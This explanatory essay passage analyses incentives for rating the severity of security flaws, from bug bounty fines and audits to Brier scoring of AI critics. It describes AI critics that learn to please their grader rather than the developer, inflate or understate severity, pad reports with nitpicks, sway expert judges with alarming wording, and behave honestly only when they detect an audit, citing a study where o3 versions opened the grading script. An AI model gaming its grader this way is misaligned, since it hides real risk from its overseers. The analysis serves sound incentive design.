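| 50% | $1,150 | $2,500 |

If a downgrade carries no penalty, reporters gain by inflating a severity rating even when staff are rarely fooled, because they still receive the Medium reward after most failed attempts. Reducing staff errors from 30% to 10% cuts the penalty needed to deter inflation by about three quarters.

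### What a trained critic might learn

A developer could recreate this incentive by accident. Suppose a judge model rates the severity of each finding, and the critic earns more points for severe ones. If an alarming description sometimes raises the judge's rating, and the penalty for failing is small, training will favour alarming descriptions. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the critic occasionally produces such descriptions.

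Penalties for false alarms can lead a critic to understate severity. Suppose a critic earns 5 points for any real flaw, loses 10 for a false alarm it labelled severe and loses 1 for a false alarm it labelled minor. If it suspects a severe flaw that has a 50% chance of being real, it would lose 2.5 points on average by labelling the flaw severe and gain 2 by labelling it minor.

- Label it severe: 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5 points
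- Say nothing: 0 points
- Label it minor: 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 points

The critic does best by rating a possibly disastrous flaw as minor. If the developer removed the minor rating, the critic would do best by not reporting the flaw.

There is evidence that models can learn to follow their grader rather than their developer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer intended.

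Two copies of a model were trained on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

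| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The models tested were intermediate versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from a training run without safety training, so they may not represent released models. The study also tested preferences in coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Another model, which had learned to cheat on its tests, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

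A critic might plausibly rate flaws to please its grader in the same way, but this is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues did not test severity ratings. Other experiments support parts of it. Yang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues found that training rewards made critics of mathematical answers either more willing or more reluctant to object, but neither group trained critics to rate severity.

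Models also overrate security flaws, but the known examples don't show why. Claude Mythos Preview reported five issues in curl. The maintainers confirmed one, of low severity, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. A misunderstanding of how people use curl could also explain these mistakes.

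Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether a critic's high severity ratings come from its beliefs about the grader or from a lack of context. They would teach one copy of the critic that its grader prefers high ratings, teach another copy that the grader prefers low ones, and have both rate the same flaws. If the ratings differed, beliefs about the grader would be affecting them. If both copies rated the flaws equally high, lack of context would be the more likely cause.

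### Having someone else set the rating

One remedy is to have someone other than the finder rate severity. In Code4rena's contests, researchers look for flaws in blockchain software. Under its *Judging criteria*, a judge decides whether each finding is valid and how severe it is. The sponsoring company can comment, and so can certified researchers during a 48-hour review period, but the judge has the final say.

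A judge without a stake in the result can still be wrong. CISA gained nothing from the first curl score, yet it later judged that score 5.7 points too high. Maintainers tend to know their software best, but they have a stake because they would have to do the repair. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally defers to maintainers when the two disagree about severity, except in cases such as credible evidence of an attack. This uses the maintainers' knowledge, but it also gives the final say to people with a stake in the rating.

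Publishing several ratings side by side makes bias easier to detect. Anthropic lets visitors filter its dashboard by the severity that Claude, the outside security firm or the maintainer assigned. If one of them consistently rates flaws higher or lower than the others, readers can look for the reason.

A developer could have a second model rate a flaw's severity without seeing the AI critic's proposed rating. But the critic's description of the flaw can still influence the second model, and the two may share blind spots, as the models in Jafarikhah and colleagues' study did.

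### Paying for demonstrated harm

A programme can also require more proof for more serious claims. Code4rena does this, and recommends a working demonstration for high-severity findings. The Ethereum Foundation required a demonstration with every submission to a contest on Fusaka, a planned upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain.

*SPECA* (2026) reports that the contest also defined severity by the share of the network a flaw affects: more than 50% for Critical, more than 33% for High, more than 5% for Medium and more than 0.01% for Low. A flaw that can disrupt only 10% of the network is therefore Medium, however alarming the report sounds. Such thresholds leave less room for argument, but most software has no equally clear measure of harm. The contest still received 366 submissions for 101 valid issues, though some of the extra submissions may have been duplicates.

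A reporter can prove that a flaw exists and still choose a misleading set-up. For example, the demonstration may work but assume that the attacker already has administrator rights, as in the exaggerated reports that the Huntr maintainers described. A structured form can help a judge notice this, but Feng and colleagues warn that it also gives a reporter "a precise place to overstate".

Demanding proof can also make ratings too low. A responsible reporter may stop before doing real damage, and some harms appear only when two flaws combine. The Ethereum contest did not let participants chain unrelated findings. Under that rule, the two flaws that together let an attacker escape from "/safedir" through a link would get separate ratings, even if only the combination was dangerous.

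### Penalties and random audits

Under Code4rena's rules, a finding with a "clearly overinflated severity" earns nothing and damages the researcher's record. In the earlier example, losing the payment would not be enough to stop inflation, because claiming High would still earn $600 on average (0.3 × $2,000), compared with $400 for an honest claim. The damage to the researcher's record would have to be worth at least another $400 per downgrade, and someone who can start again under a new name may not care about their record.

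Larger penalties discourage honest claims too. Suppose a reporter has found a real flaw but doesn't know whether it is Medium or High. A judge will determine the true level. A correct High claim earns $2,000, an incorrect one earns $500 minus a fine, and a Medium claim earns $500 even if the flaw turns out to be High.

| Fine | The reporter claims High if the chance that it is High exceeds |
|---|---|
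| $0 | 0% |
| $500 | 25% |
| $1,500 | 50% |
| $6,000 | 80% |

If the fine for overstating severity equals the difference between the rewards for the two levels, the reporter will claim whichever level is more likely. With a much larger fine, reporters would rate many flaws that are probably serious as Medium. Code4rena's rules partly counteract this understatement by reducing the credit for a report that doesn't identify the greatest harm a flaw can do.

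Vendors need a deterrent as well. Code4rena's rules for bug bounties have included an appeal that can penalise either side. The researcher pays a $400 deposit, and a judge reviews the finding. If the researcher wins, the vendor pays a $400 fee and the researcher gets the deposit back. If the judge decides the flaw isn't High or Critical, the researcher loses the deposit.

With $1,500 at stake, a researcher should appeal if the chance of winning is above $400 / $1,900, or 21%. But the $400 fee is too small to deter a vendor that cares only about money. Wrongly downgrading a High flaw saves the vendor $1,500 if the decision stands and costs it $400 if the researcher appeals and wins. Downgrading therefore saves the vendor money on average unless researchers successfully appeal at least 79% of such downgrades.

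A programme that can't check every rating could audit a random sample. Suppose it pays all other High claims as stated, and that an audit always exposes an inflated one. The reporter gains $1,500 if there is no audit and pays the fine if there is one. Inflation stops paying when:

- Fine > $1,500 × (1 − audit rate) / audit rate

The fine has to exceed $1,500 if half the claims are audited, and $13,500 if one in ten is. A programme could hardly collect the larger fine from a stranger online.

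Rare audits are more practical during training, when developers can penalise a critic as heavily as they like. They work only if the critic can't tell when an audit is coming. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, versions of o3 looked for the grader in up to a third of attempts, for example by opening the grading script. A critic that could recognise audits might learn to rate honestly only when it expected one.

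### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Fines and rewards for a single level encourage reporters and critics to make strategic choices when they are unsure. Asking for a probability can avoid this. Suppose a critic states r, the probability that a later verdict will call a flaw severe. The verdict, y, is 1 for severe and 0 for not severe. The Brier score, originally a way to evaluate weather forecasts, gives the critic a penalty equal to the squared error:

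- Penalty = (r − y)²

If the critic actually believes that the probability is p, it expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p:

- Expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
- = r² − 2pr + p
- = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The critic can't change p(1 − p) by stating a different number. The other part, (r − p)², is a square, so it is never negative and equals zero only when r = p. The critic therefore minimises its expected penalty by stating exactly what it believes.

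Squaring the distance between r and y is essential. The table shows a critic that believes a flaw has a 30% chance of being severe, and the last column uses the unsquared distance.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Without squaring, the critic does best by stating 0%, and the overseer never learns about the 30% risk.

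The proof covers how a critic rates a finding, not which findings it reports. The Brier penalty is never negative, so a critic that can choose what to report would do best by reporting nothing. If the developer adds 0.25 points per finding to prevent this, the critic averages about 0.24 points for a nitpick with a 1% chance of being severe and zero for a finding with a 50% chance. It would then pad the list with obvious nitpicks. Developers can avoid both problems by giving the critic a fixed list of findings to rate.

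Any extra reward for high ratings also invalidates the proof. If the critic earns 0.4 × r in addition to the Brier score, its best answer is 20 percentage points above its true belief, capped at 100%.

The method also needs trustworthy verdicts on severity, which are scarce. Attackers leave most flaws unexploited, and fixing a flaw quickly removes the chance to see what damage it would have done. Developers could have experts investigate a random sample of flaws. Scoring the critic only on that sample doesn't change its best answer, as long as the choice of sample doesn't depend on the answer it gives.

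The expert's verdict must not depend on how persuasively the critic writes. Suppose a flaw has a 30% chance of being severe, but alarming language would raise the chance of a "severe" verdict to 90%. If the critic writes neutrally and states 30%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If it writes alarmingly and states 90%, the penalty falls to 0.09, so the score rewards the critic for manipulating the expert and accurately predicting the result. If the verdicts come from a vendor that plays down its own flaws, the critic will learn to play them down as well.
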